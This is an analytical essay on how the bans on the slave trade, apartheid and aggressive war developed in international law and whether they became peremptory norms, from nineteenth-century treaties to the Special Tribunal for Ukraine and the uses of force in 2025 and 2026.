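Britain dates the ban on the slave trade too late. EJIL: Talk!'s *Analysing Objections to the UN Declaration on the Trafficking of Enslaved Africans* cites the 1815 declaration and the Brussels Act as evidence of an emerging custom, along with Britain's own role in enforcing it. The Berlin Act, which Britain signed in 1885, is even stronger evidence against Britain's date because it described slave trading as forbidden under international law. But *Le Louis* and *The Antelope* show that the 1815 declaration did not make the trade unlawful for everyone, and the Atlantic trade was over by the 1880s. A customary ban that formed between 1825 and 1885 would therefore cover only the last part of the Atlantic trade, and slavery itself remained lawful for longer.

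Supporters of reparations have three main answers. One is that the trade was always unlawful. Opinio Juris' *Establishing “Retrospective” State Responsibility for the Crime Against Humanity of Transatlantic Slavery* (2026) sets out a version in which later statements of the law of humanity reveal a law that already existed, so rulings to the contrary were wrong. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors the treaty against racial discrimination, also wrote in August 2026 that the practice was unlawful under several frameworks before the nineteenth-century treaties, citing a single working paper. The General Assembly named an African source, the Manden Charter of 1235, which protected life and physical integrity in the Mali Empire. The Charter is evidence of a legal tradition hostile to such treatment, but it falls far short of showing that European states had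 accepted a rule against it.

The second answer is to challenge the intertemporal rule. Luis Eslava argues in Verfassungsblog's *Three Lessons from the UN Declaration on Enslavement* (2026) that the rule insulates past distributions of wealth and power from present claims. It does, and it now protects the states that wrote the old law. That is a reason to change the rule, but it does not show that the rule has changed. Peremptory norms also fit the rule closely. Under Article 64, a new norm "emerges" and voids conflicting treaties from then on, which would make no sense if the norm had always existed.

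The Committee's remaining argument is the most secure because it does not depend on past law. The Committee concedes that the lingering effects of a completed act are not in themselves a continuing breach, but it says that states must remedy racial discrimination that exists now, including discrimination that slavery caused. In a comment on the EJIL: Talk! post in April, Sara Wissmann had called this approach more promising than trying to treat the original wrong as one that continues today. The Committee weakens its case when it adds that the later crystallization of *jus cogens* makes the intertemporal defence insufficient, because conduct cannot have breached a norm that crystallized only afterwards.

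The vote settles little about the past. The 123 states in favour are about 64 percent of the UN's members, and the abstentions came heavily from one group of regions, so the majority was neither very large nor fully representative. According to Kariuki, Ghana had also told other delegations throughout the talks that the text was not a legal document. EJIL: Talk! concludes that a sponsor who says this to win votes will struggle to present those votes later as evidence of legal conviction. None of this casts doubt on the current ban, since Britain affirmed, when explaining its abstention, that treaties and custom now prohibit both slavery and the slave trade.

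## How did apartheid become an international crime?

Apartheid was the system through which South Africa's white minority ruled everyone else from 1948 until the early 1990s. The law classified each person by race, and that classification determined where people could live, whom they could marry, what work they could do and whether they could vote. South African governments told foreign critics that these laws were a domestic matter. Unlike the slave trade, which had crossed the open sea, apartheid operated mostly inside one country, so its opponents had to overcome this argument before an international ban could form.

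### The domestic jurisdiction defence

Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter bars the organization from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". In 1946, two years before apartheid became official policy, India complained to the UN about a new South African law that restricted where people of Indian descent could own or occupy land. Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, had helped write the Charter's preamble, which affirms fundamental human rights, but he argued that the complaint fell under Article 2(7) and wanted the International Court of Justice to rule on this. India replied that the two governments had made agreements on the subject and that the dispute was damaging relations between them. The General Assembly sided with India by 32 votes to 15, with 7 abstentions, and did not consult the Court.

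Those agreements made India's case unusually strong. No foreign government had a similar agreement about black South Africans, so wider complaints had to rest on the Charter. Under Articles 55 and 56, members pledge to promote human rights without distinction as to race, and a subject is no longer purely domestic once a state has made a treaty promise about it. Dugard (2010) writes in a note for the United Nations on the 1973 convention that the Assembly condemned apartheid on this basis every year from 1952 to 1990.

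In March 1960 police at Sharpeville killed 69 people during a protest against the pass laws, which controlled the movement of black South Africans. The Security Council condemned South Africa's policies on 1 April. The killings explain the Council's new tone better than the arrival of new African member states, which EBSCO credits, because those states joined the United Nations from September onwards. Britain abstained from the April vote, but a year later it told the General Assembly that apartheid was so exceptional that the United Nations could treat it as a case apart. This position allowed Britain to condemn apartheid without conceding that the United Nations might examine other countries' domestic laws.

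The new African members changed what the Assembly was willing to demand. In 1962 it asked states to break off diplomatic relations with South Africa and boycott its goods. In 1966 it called apartheid a crime against humanity for the first time, as BADIL's *The Prohibition of Apartheid in International Law* notes. These resolutions were recommendations, and South Africa's main trading partners mostly ignored the call for a boycott.

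### The 1965 convention and the Namibia opinion

The UN General Assembly adopted the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination in 1965, with no votes against. The convention is binding, and in Article 3 its parties condemn "racial segregation and apartheid" and undertake to prevent, prohibit and eradicate such practices in territories under their jurisdiction. The article does not define either term or make anyone criminally liable. South Africa did not join until 1998, after apartheid had ended.

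In 1971 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question from a United Nations body but does not bind states as a judgment would. It concerned Namibia, which South Africa had governed since 1920 under a League of Nations mandate. The General Assembly had ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa had stayed and applied apartheid there. South Africa offered evidence that its policy was meant to benefit the population. The Court held that it did not need this evidence, because enforcing distinctions based exclusively on race, in a way that denied fundamental human rights, was "a flagrant violation of the purposes and principles of the Charter" whatever the government's motives.

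The domestic jurisdiction defence was weakest in Namibia because the territory had an international status, which the Court mentioned in its reasoning. The opinion therefore did not directly condemn the same laws inside South Africa. But South Africa's Charter pledge also covered its own population, and it is hard to see why the same distinctions would violate the Charter in Namibia but not in South Africa.

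### The crime in the 1973 convention

In November 1971, Guinea and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to punish apartheid. The UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *International Convention on the Suppression and Punishment of the Crime of Apartheid* traces the draft through the Commission on Human Rights, where a working group of nine states revised it in 1973. The group had no Western members and consisted of Bulgaria, Chile, Ecuador, Egypt, India, the Philippines, Senegal, the Soviet Union and Zaire.

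The convention classes apartheid as a crime against humanity. The United Nations' *International Convention on the Suppression and Punishment of the Crime of Apartheid* defines the crime as certain "inhuman acts" that people commit for the purpose of establishing and maintaining domination by one racial group over another and systematically oppressing it. The acts include:

- murder, torture and arbitrary imprisonment of members of a racial group
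- living conditions calculated to destroy a group physically
- laws that keep a group out of political, social, economic or cultural life, for example by denying it education, work or free movement
- laws that divide the population by race, for example through separate reserves or a ban on mixed marriages
- exploitation of a group's labour, especially forced labour
- persecution of people because they oppose apartheid

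The definition covers policies "as practised in southern Africa" but is not confined to that region. Officials, members of organizations and private individuals can all be guilty, wherever they live. Any state party can try a suspect who comes within its reach, even a foreigner who acted abroad against other foreigners. Lawyers call this universal jurisdiction. The text also mentions an international criminal court, which did not yet exist. The Commission on Human Rights later asked for a study of how to create one. Bassiouni and Derby carried it out in *Final Report on the Establishment of an International Criminal Court*, but it did not lead to a court at the time.

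### Who voted for it

The Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, voted on the draft on 26 October 1973. The UN General Assembly's *2008th meeting* (1973) records 93 votes in favour, 1 against and 24 abstentions. Portugal, which still ruled Angola and Mozambique, cast the vote against. The United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and all five Nordic countries abstained. So did Botswana and Lesotho, and Brazil and Colombia were the only Latin American states to abstain.

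The full Assembly adopted the convention on 30 November by 91 votes to 4, with 26 abstentions and 14 members not voting. The entry for the UN General Assembly's *International Convention on the Suppression and Punishment of the Crime of Apartheid* (1973) gives only these totals, because the Assembly did not record how each country voted. An editorial note to the United Nations' *Convention on the Suppression and Punishment of the Crime of Apartheid* (1974) names the four opponents as Portugal, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Britain and the United States had abstained five weeks earlier. According to Hansard (1973), a minister confirmed Britain's vote to the House of Lords in December but did not explain the change.

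### What Western governments objected to

Almost every government that abstained in October also condemned apartheid. Their legal objections, which appear in that day's two meeting records, were mainly about criminal law:

- Britain and the United States did not accept that apartheid was a crime against humanity. Britain said the term had an established and specialized meaning. At the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, crimes against humanity had required a connection with war.
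- The Nordic countries objected to universal jurisdiction. New Zealand said states had reserved such powers for a short list of offences, such as piracy and hijacking, and had not included them even in the Genocide Convention. It warned that any country with a racial minority could see its citizens prosecuted abroad.
- Canada and Japan thought the definition too vague for a criminal offence. Spain pointed out that one article required a purpose of domination and another did not.
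- Britain argued that the parties to a treaty had no power to give the Commission on Human Rights new duties.

According to the UN General Assembly's record of the morning debate, the United States also argued that the convention was redundant because the 1965 convention and the Genocide Convention already covered the same subject. This argument was less convincing because the United States was not yet a party to either treaty. It ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988 and the 1965 convention in 1994.

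Zambia's delegate said that the legal arguments were really about national interests connected with South Africa. The claim had some basis, since the abstainers included South Africa's largest trading partners. But the legal doubts were not simply a pretext, since Turkey, Tunisia, Cyprus and Costa Rica shared some of them and still voted for the convention. Tunisia's delegate said she preferred an imperfect text to a delay. Botswana and Lesotho, which depended heavily on South Africa's economy, said they would find parts of the convention difficult to implement.

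Portugal's delegate made a different objection, arguing that the convention ignored the principle of non-interference in a state's internal affairs, which was South Africa's old defence. No other delegate who explained a vote that day relied on that principle.

### Later treaties and a narrower definition

The Apartheid Convention entered into force in 1976, and *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* counts 109 parties. *The Crime against Humanity of Apartheid in a Post-Apartheid World* (2015) found that no industrialized Western state had ratified it by 2015 and that no court had ever tried anyone for the crime. In April 2025 a South African court allowed prosecutors to charge two former policemen with apartheid as a crime against humanity, over the killing of student activists in 1982.

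Many of the states that rejected the convention accepted the crime in other treaties. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which updates the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, makes practices of apartheid a war crime in international armed conflicts. Parties must prosecute suspects of any nationality or hand them over for trial. Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan eventually joined, although in 1973 they had refused the convention, which gave states similar powers. They may have found the duty easier to accept because it applied only in war and formed part of a system they already used. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

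The International Criminal Court's Rome Statute of 1998 extends the crime to peacetime. Its drafters added apartheid to the list of crimes against humanity in a late compromise, four years after the end of white rule. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Japan are members, and the United States is not. The Statute defines apartheid more narrowly than the 1973 convention does:

| | 1973 convention | Rome Statute |
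|---|---|---|
| Acts | A list that includes discriminatory laws on work, education and marriage | Inhumane acts similar in character to other crimes against humanity, such as murder, torture and deportation |
| Setting | Racial domination and systematic oppression | An institutionalized regime of racial domination and systematic oppression, and a widespread or systematic attack on civilians |
| Purpose | To establish and maintain domination | To maintain the regime |
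| Courts | Those of any party, or an international court | The International Criminal Court, normally only for acts on a member's territory or by a member's nationals |

The 1973 list explicitly includes bans on mixed marriages. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would have to show that such a ban was comparable in nature and gravity to the other crimes against humanity. The 1973 definition would also more easily cover a government that had just begun to build a system of racial domination, because the Statute requires an intention to maintain an existing regime.

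### Did the states "as a whole" accept the ban?

The 1973 convention banned apartheid and also allowed any state to put foreigners on trial for it. A government could accept the ban but reject the provision on trials, so the vote on the convention doesn't measure support for the ban alone. If it did, the ban would fall short of the very large and representative majority that a peremptory norm needs, because a whole region withheld its support.

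At least one opponent of the 1973 convention, Britain, accepted that apartheid was already prohibited. In Hansard, its minister said that Britain had ratified the 1965 convention, which "prohibits all the manifestations of apartheid covered by this new Convention". When a state votes against a treaty because an earlier one already forbids the conduct, its position is evidence for the prohibition. The distinction between opposing the treaty and opposing the prohibition therefore resolves most of the difficulty about custom. It helps less with the crime as the 1973 text defines it, and the convention's broad definition and wide jurisdiction may still bind only its parties.

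The October debate also leaves a gap in the proof that the ban on apartheid is peremptory. The debate was about crimes and courts, so delegates had no particular reason to discuss whether an agreement could ever permit apartheid. Better evidence came in 1976, when South Africa declared independence for Transkei, one of the "homelands" to which it assigned black South Africans so that it could strip them of citizenship. Transkei's leaders had agreed to independence, but the General Assembly declared it invalid with no votes against. The United States did not vote for the resolution, but it also withheld recognition, as did every other established state except South Africa. Governments were refusing to let a local agreement make part of apartheid lawful, which is close to treating the ban as one that allows no derogation.

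Apartheid was probably under a peremptory ban by the late 1970s, although no document gives a date. South Africa had objected from the start, but persistent objection gives no exemption from a peremptory norm. In *Between Stability and Responsiveness in International Law*, Tladi attributes the peremptory status of the ban on racial discrimination to apartheid and the United Nations' concerted response to it. The International Law Commission lists "racial discrimination and apartheid" as a single item, so it did not have to distinguish between them.

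### The 2024 opinion on the Occupied Palestinian Territory

The International Court of Justice had to deal with that boundary in July 2024, when it answered the General Assembly's question about the legal consequences of Israel's policies in the Occupied Palestinian Territory. According to its *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), the Court found that Israel's laws and measures in the West Bank and East Jerusalem keep Israeli settlers and Palestinians almost completely separate, physically through settlements, roads and restrictions on movement, and legally because Israel applies different bodies of law to the two groups. The Court held that this breached Article 3 of the 1965 convention.

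Article 3 covers both racial segregation and apartheid, and the Court did not specify which it had found. Segregation alone would be enough for a breach. Human Rights Watch (2024) counts apartheid among the opinion's important conclusions, which goes further than the Court's wording.

The judges disagreed about what the finding meant. Nawaf Salam, then the Court's president, considered that Israel's policies amounted to apartheid. Dire Tladi, by then a judge, read the Court's finding as one of apartheid. Georg Nolte voted with the majority on other points but rejected the finding on Article 3. Nolte (2024), *Separate Opinion of Judge Nolte*, argues that both segregation and apartheid require a special intent and that the Court had too little information to establish it. His view would bring Article 3 closer to the criminal definitions, which require a purpose of domination. It would also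 make the ban harder to enforce against states, because governments rarely announce such a purpose. The Court avoided choosing between the definitions, so the scope of the ban on apartheid remains unsettled, although its peremptory status is not in serious doubt.

The Court was more direct about self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political status. It held that the right is a peremptory norm "in cases of foreign occupation such as the present case". It had never called the right peremptory before, and the Geneva International Centre for Justice lists the statement among the opinion's main findings. But the Court did not set out evidence that states accept the right as one that permits no derogation, and its wording leaves open whether the right is also peremptory outside foreign occupation, for example when a region wants to secede.

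## How did aggressive war become unlawful?

In 1846 the United States went to war with Mexico. President James Polk's stated grievances included Mexico's unpaid debts to American citizens. American troops took Mexico City the next year, and in the peace treaty of 1848 Mexico gave up about half its territory for $15 million and relief from the debts. Both the war and the treaty were lawful by the standards of the time.

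### The older law of war

From Hugo Grotius in the seventeenth century onwards, lawyers treated war as a way to enforce legal claims, because no court could make one government pay another. There was also no judge to decide whose claim was good, so the law gave both sides the same rights. The winner kept the land it took, whatever the merits of its claim. A peace treaty signed while enemy troops occupied the loser's capital was still binding, although a private contract signed at gunpoint would have been void. Neutral states had to treat both sides alike, so they could not lawfully cut off trade with the attacker alone.

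The first limits on war were partial. In a 1907 convention, states agreed not to use force to collect contract debts unless the debtor refused arbitration. In 1919, members of the League of Nations promised to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and to wait three months after the result before going to war. If these procedures failed, a member could still lawfully go to war.

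### The Pact of 1928 and Manchukuo

Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer, had campaigned since the First World War to make war illegal. In 1927 Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, proposed that France and the United States renounce war with each other. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, did not want what looked like an alliance with France, so he suggested a treaty open to all states. Fifteen states signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in Paris on 27 August 1928, and by 1939 about sixty had joined, most of the states at the time.

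The Pact has only two substantive articles. In the first, the parties condemn war as a way of solving international disputes and renounce it as an instrument of national policy. In the second, they agree to settle their disputes only by peaceful means. The Pact does not define war or provide for enforcement, and several governments stated before signing that they kept the right of self-defence and would judge for themselves when they needed it.

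Japan used both gaps in September 1931, when its army seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China. It never declared war, and it called the operation self-defence. In 1932 it set up a nominally independent state there, Manchukuo. Henry Stimson, Kellogg's successor, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognize any situation, treaty or agreement brought about in violation of the Pact. The League's Assembly adopted the same policy in March 1932. Few governments other than Japan's allies ever recognized Manchukuo, and China recovered the territory in 1945.

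Stimson's policy resembles a peremptory norm in that it denied effect to agreements as well as to conquests, so China could not have made the seizure lawful by signing Manchuria away. But it depended on individual governments, which could abandon it. Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936, and Britain and France recognized the conquest two years later because they hoped to keep Italy away from Germany.

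### Nuremberg and the charge of retroactive punishment

In August 1945 the Allies created the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg and gave it power to try "crimes against peace", which meant planning, preparing, starting or waging an aggressive war or a war in breach of treaties. The German defence lawyers objected that nobody could be punished for an act that was not a crime when he committed it. They accepted that Germany had joined the Kellogg-Briand Pact, but pointed out that the Pact did not call war a crime or mention a penalty for individuals.

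The judges described the rule against retroactive punishment as a principle of justice, and held that it would be more unjust to free men who had attacked their neighbours in defiance of treaties and must have known they were doing wrong. They also reasoned that a state that renounces war as an instrument of policy accepts that such a war is illegal and that those who plan it commit a crime. The Pact set no penalties, but the judges pointed out that the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare set none either, and military courts had long punished soldiers who broke its rules. They rejected the argument that only states could breach the Pact, replying that international crimes are committed by men, not "abstract entities".

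The argument from the Hague rules is weaker than it looks. A soldier who kills prisoners commits murder under ordinary criminal law, and the laws of war simply don't excuse him. But no domestic law in 1939 made it a crime for a minister to plan an invasion of another country. The Pact shows convincingly that Germany's wars were unlawful, but treating an unlawful war as a crime by individuals was new. Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge at the parallel trial of Japanese leaders in Tokyo, dissented partly for this reason. The Nuremberg judges may also have had doubts, since they convicted twelve men of crimes against peace but sentenced none of them to death for that crime alone.

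In December 1946 the UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the principles of the Nuremberg charter and judgment. After that, leaders who started a war could hardly claim they had not been warned.

### The Charter, the 1974 definition and *Nicaragua*

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter (1945) forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The word "force" closes the gap that Japan had used in Manchuria, since an undeclared attack is still a use of force. The Charter allows force in two cases. A state may defend itself, alone or with others, if an armed attack occurs (Article 51), and the Security Council may authorize force, as it did in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

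A rule in the Charter binds only UN members. Johnston (2018), in *Derogation and the scope of the jus cogens norm*, finds that governments were treating the ban as custom, independent of the Charter, by 1966 at the latest. As custom, the ban also bound non-members such as Switzerland, which did not join the UN until 2002. In its 1970 declaration on friendly relations, the General Assembly added that states shall not recognize any acquisition of territory by the threat or use of force, which turned Stimson's policy into a general rule.

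The Assembly did not agree on a definition of aggression until 1974. Resolution 3314 lists examples such as invasion, bombardment, blockade, and sending armed bands to carry out attacks of similar gravity. The first state to use force is presumed to be the aggressor, but the Security Council may conclude otherwise given the circumstances, including how serious the acts were. The Assembly wrote the definition to guide the Council, not to serve as a criminal code.

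In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether custom banned the use of force, because an American reservation prevented it from applying multilateral treaties such as the Charter. It held that custom contained a similar ban, and that the United States had broken it in the early 1980s by having its agents lay mines in Nicaraguan ports, attacking ports and oil installations, and arming and training the *contras*, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

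States use force often, and custom depends on what states do, so the Court had to explain how a customary rule against force could survive. It reasoned that practice does not have to conform perfectly. When a state breaks a rule but justifies its conduct under one of the rule's exceptions, that justification confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies. The United States had done this by claiming to defend El Salvador, whose rebels received arms from Nicaragua. The Court rejected the claim because supplying arms to rebels is not an armed attack, and only an armed attack gives rise to a right of self-defence.

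The judgment is less clear on whether the ban is peremptory. In it, the Court reported that the International Law Commission had called the Charter's law on force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory norm. Many lawyers take this as the Court's endorsement, but Johnston points out that the Court cited the Commission's view to show that the ban was custom, which is only the first step of the modern test for a peremptory norm. She found that by 2018 the Court had never expressly called any rule on the use of force peremptory, though several of its judges had done so in separate opinions.

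### Is all unlawful force covered, or only aggression?

Governments have been more willing than the Court to use the word "peremptory", but they have not all applied it to the same rule. According to Johnston, delegates at Vienna gave the ban on force as an example of a peremptory norm more often than any other rule. In later cases, Canada told the Court that Article 2(4)'s ban on the use of force was peremptory, while Spain also included the ban on threats of force. The Commission's list of eight peremptory norms includes the ban on aggression, the graver kind of force, but not the wider ban on force.

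The main reason to doubt that the ban on force is peremptory is that it has exceptions. A peremptory norm permits no derogation, but states may use force in self-defence. James Green pressed this objection in a 2011 article. One way to avoid it is to limit the peremptory norm to aggression, because lawful self-defence is never aggression.

Johnston keeps the wider norm but defines it so that it has no exceptions. She takes derogation to mean any rule that would make conduct contrary to the norm lawful, and infers that a peremptory norm cannot have exceptions. On her account, the norm therefore forbids force that is neither lawful self-defence nor lawfully authorized by the Security Council. Ordinary law, which states can change more easily, determines when force is lawful on either ground.

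Johnston's broad meaning of derogation may not be necessary. If derogation means only contracting out of a rule, as in the law of treaties, then self-defence is not a derogation, because every state has the same right to it. Johnston considers and rejects this narrower reading, mainly on the basis of the law of state responsibility.

The dispute matters most when a treaty allows force. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, part of the settlement that made Cyprus independent, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in July 1974. If the peremptory norm covers all unlawful force, the treaty could not have authorized even a small landing that had no other legal basis. If the norm covers only aggression, the clause might have permitted a brief operation to restore the constitution.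 Under either reading, the clause could not have justified Turkey's occupation of more than a third of the island.

The African Union's founding treaty raises the same question today. It allows the Union to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Supporters say members consented to this when they joined, so an intervention would not be unlawful force in the first place. Critics doubt that a government can consent to an invasion years in advance and bind its successors.

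Kleinlein, in *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)*, reports that the great majority of scholars consider the whole ban on the use of force peremptory, and he finds this view more plausible. It also fits better with what states have said. The evidence is weaker than it is for aggression, though, because a government that calls Article 2(4) peremptory may be thinking only of invasions.

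### The crime of aggression after Kampala

The Rome Statute of 1998 listed aggression among the crimes of the International Criminal Court (ICC) but left the definition for later, as the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap* recounts. The members agreed on a definition at Kampala, Uganda, in 2010. The crime is the planning, preparation, initiation or execution of an act of aggression, and only a person who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. An ordinary soldier who takes part in an invasion is therefore not guilty of aggression. The members used the 1974 list to define which acts count as aggression.

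The act must also be a "manifest violation" of the Charter by its character, gravity and scale. This threshold excludes border skirmishes and probably also operations whose legality is open to serious argument, such as a limited intervention to stop a massacre, though the text does not mention these. The crime is therefore narrower than Article 2(4)'s ban on the use of force by states, and a government can break that ban without any of its leaders committing the crime.

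A case can reach the ICC by two routes:

- The Security Council can refer it. This works against the leaders of any state, but each of the five permanent members can veto a referral.
- A member state can refer it, or the Prosecutor can open it on her or his own initiative. If the Council has not found an act of aggression within six months, the Prosecutor needs the approval of the Court's pre-trial judges. Members may opt out in advance.

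Article 15bis(5) further limits the second route. Siegle explains in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* that the ICC cannot use this route for aggression committed by a non-party state's nationals or on its territory. For the other three crimes, the ICC has jurisdiction if the crime took place on a state party's territory, whatever the suspect's nationality.

According to the Nuremberg Academy, the members agreed at Kampala that this jurisdiction would start only after 1 January 2017, at least thirty ratifications and another vote. They voted for it in December 2017, and it began in July 2018. At the December vote, they also confirmed that, without a Council referral, the ICC cannot try aggression by or against a member that has not ratified the amendments.

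| Situation | Genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes | Aggression |
|---|---|---|
| A non-party invades a member | The ICC can try the invader's nationals for crimes on the member's territory | No jurisdiction |
| A member invades a non-party | The ICC can try the member's nationals | No jurisdiction |
| One member invades another | The ICC can try nationals of both | Only if both have ratified the amendments and the attacker has not opted out |
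| The Security Council refers the case | The ICC can try nationals of any state | The ICC can try leaders of any state |

Russia is not a member, so its invasion of Ukraine falls in the first row. The ICC can prosecute Russians for war crimes in Ukraine, and in March 2023 it issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children. But it cannot prosecute him for the decision to invade. Ukraine became a member on 1 January 2025, but the ICC still cannot prosecute the crime of aggression, because the rule also depends on whether Russia is a member. Russia would veto any referral by the Council.

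In April 2025 a group of ICC members from several regions proposed an amendment to bring aggression into line with the other crimes. According to Opinio Juris' *A Historic Chance Missed* (2025), Liechtenstein added a draft resolution explaining how the change would fit with the Kampala amendments. The members met in New York that July. ASIL notes that by then 49 of the 125 members had ratified the Kampala amendments and the ICC had not opened any investigations into aggression. In its resolution, the ICC Assembly of States Parties noted that some members wanted to preserve the balance they had reached at Kampala, and postponed the proposal to a special session in 2029.

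Campaigners for the amendment blame a handful of governments. GIPA's *Outcome of the Special Session* names France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan, and says that most of the members present supported the amendment. France and Britain also support a special tribunal for Russia's leaders. It is hard to see a principled reason for supporting the tribunal but not the amendment, although states that send troops abroad would understandably prefer a court limited to one war.

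### The Special Tribunal for Ukraine

On 25 June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, agreed to set up a Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine. The tribunal's authority comes from Ukraine's right to punish crimes on its territory, so it needs neither Russia's consent nor a Security Council vote. Its statute repeats the Kampala definition and the "manifest violation" threshold. It also directs the judges to take account of the General Assembly's resolutions on Ukraine, one of which, in March 2022, deplored Russia's "aggression" as a violation of Article 2(4).

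Under the tribunal's statute, no official position relieves a person of responsibility. But if the Prosecutor indicts a serving president, prime minister or foreign minister, the judge must suspend the case until that person leaves office or the court receives an appropriate waiver. The Prosecutor can keep collecting evidence. Quénivet (2026), in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities*, concedes that this will disappoint anyone who hoped for a second Nuremberg, but argues that the rule follows the 2002 *Arrest Warrant* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister is immune from prosecution in another country's courts. So the tribunal cannot try Putin while he is president, although he is the person most responsible for the invasion.

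The tribunal can try other suspects in their absence if it has taken all reasonable steps to bring them to court. Anyone it convicts this way has the right to a retrial. In *Justice for the crime of aggression*, Ukhorskiy, who supports the tribunal, illustrates the critics' case with the Special Tribunal for Lebanon. That court held trials without the accused, spent a billion dollars in fifteen years and convicted three people, none of whom it caught. Ukhorskiy replies that victims value a public judgment even when the accused is absent. This may be true, but it gives little reason to think that such trials would deter an invasion.

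In May 2026, 36 states and the European Union said they would join the committee that will fund and manage the tribunal. The Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine* lists only two states from outside Europe, Australia and Costa Rica. The list omits the United States and four EU members (Bulgaria, Hungary, Malta and Slovakia). In July the Netherlands offered to host the tribunal for as long as it operates, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

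The tribunal had not started work by the end of November 2026. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine calls for swift ratifications of tribunal against Russia* lists nine states that had completed their national procedures, including Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden. Ukraine's parliament approved its own membership on 25 November. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Special Tribunal on Russian aggression needs 6 more ratifications to launch*, Ukraine's foreign minister said at least six more ratifications were needed. He hoped that 2027 would be "the year of justice".

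A peace settlement could still hinder the tribunal. An American draft plan of November 2025 included a full amnesty for everyone involved in the war. Under the tribunal's statute, an amnesty does not bar prosecution, but governments that accepted one in a peace deal might not want to pay for the trials.

### Did conquest become rarer?

Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the Pact of 1928 was far more successful than its reputation suggests. They started from the Correlates of War project's list of territorial changes since 1816, a standard academic source. With a team of students, they examined about 250 possible conquests up to 2014 to see whether one state had taken land from another by force and whether other states recognized the result.

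Between 1816 and 1928 they found about 1.2 conquests a year. The average state had a 1.33 percent chance of losing territory in a given year, or roughly once in a human lifetime. After 1948 there was about one conquest every four years, and the average state's yearly risk fell to 0.17 percent, or once in about six centuries. The amount of land taken fell even further, from about 114,000 square miles a year to under 6,000.

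The fall came two decades after the Pact, and the years between were among the worst on record. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the victors of 1945 undid nearly all the conquests made since 1928, apart from the Soviet Union's, and mostly left older ones alone. If the rule had changed only in 1945, they argue, the victors would have had no reason to go back to 1928. The argument is clever but does not fit Asia well, because Japan lost not only Manchuria but also Taiwan, which it had taken in 1895, and Korea, annexed in 1910.

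Other explanations fit the date of the fall better:

- **Nuclear weapons** arrived in 1945 and made war between the great powers extremely dangerous. They explain less about borders between states that have no such weapons, and they did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.
- **American power** protected many states after 1945, and a coalition led by the United States reversed Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1991. But for most of its earlier history the United States expanded by conquest itself, so power alone does not explain why it came to defend other countries' borders.
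- **Trade** lets a country buy what it once had to seize, and modern industries are hard to capture intact. But trade was also extensive in 1914, and it did not prevent the First World War.

The end of colonial expansion must also explain part of the fall in conquest, since European empires had taken most of the land they could by 1914. Dan Altman found in a 2020 article that attempts to seize small areas remained fairly common after 1945, while attempts to conquer whole countries became rare. Governments may have learned to take areas too small to provoke a war.

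There is only one history of the world to study, so no data set can cleanly separate these causes. The law alone seems unlikely to have caused most of the change. But force and trade cannot explain why governments keep refusing to recognize conquests that they have no intention of reversing. The United States refused for half a century to recognize the Soviet Union's 1940 annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

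### Is the ban holding?

Several governments used force across borders in 2025 and 2026, and their explanations are evidence of what they think the law is. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel cited the danger of an Iranian nuclear weapon, and the United States told the Security Council it was acting in collective self-defence. In February 2026 they began a much larger campaign against Iran, again citing self-defence. Many Asian, African and Latin American governments called the attacks unlawful, while most Western governments avoided saying so.

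Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, a state that claims self-defence confirms the ban. But if the claim broadens self-defence to cover attacks that may be years away, and other governments let it pass, the ban can shrink without anyone rejecting it. Kleinlein already counted wider claims of self-defence among the pressures to narrow the norm. Other governments do sometimes object. When Israel bombed Hamas negotiators in Qatar in September 2025, all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strike, although their statement did not name Israel.

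The American raid on Venezuela on 3 January 2026 is a harder case. US forces bombed targets around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York for trial on drug charges. At the Security Council, the United States described the raid as a law enforcement operation. That argument damages the ban on aggressive war more than a weak claim of self-defence would, because it places a military attack on another state outside the ban. Many states condemned the raid, including Brazil, Mexico and Colombia. Several European governments said only that everyone should respect international law.

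Support for Ukraine at the UN has also shrunk. The General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5 in March 2022. In February 2025, a resolution that again called for Russia's withdrawal passed by only 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. Few of the states that changed their votes said the invasion had become lawful. Most seem to have been reacting to American pressure or to the prospect of peace talks, so the lower count is poor evidence that they have stopped accepting the ban.

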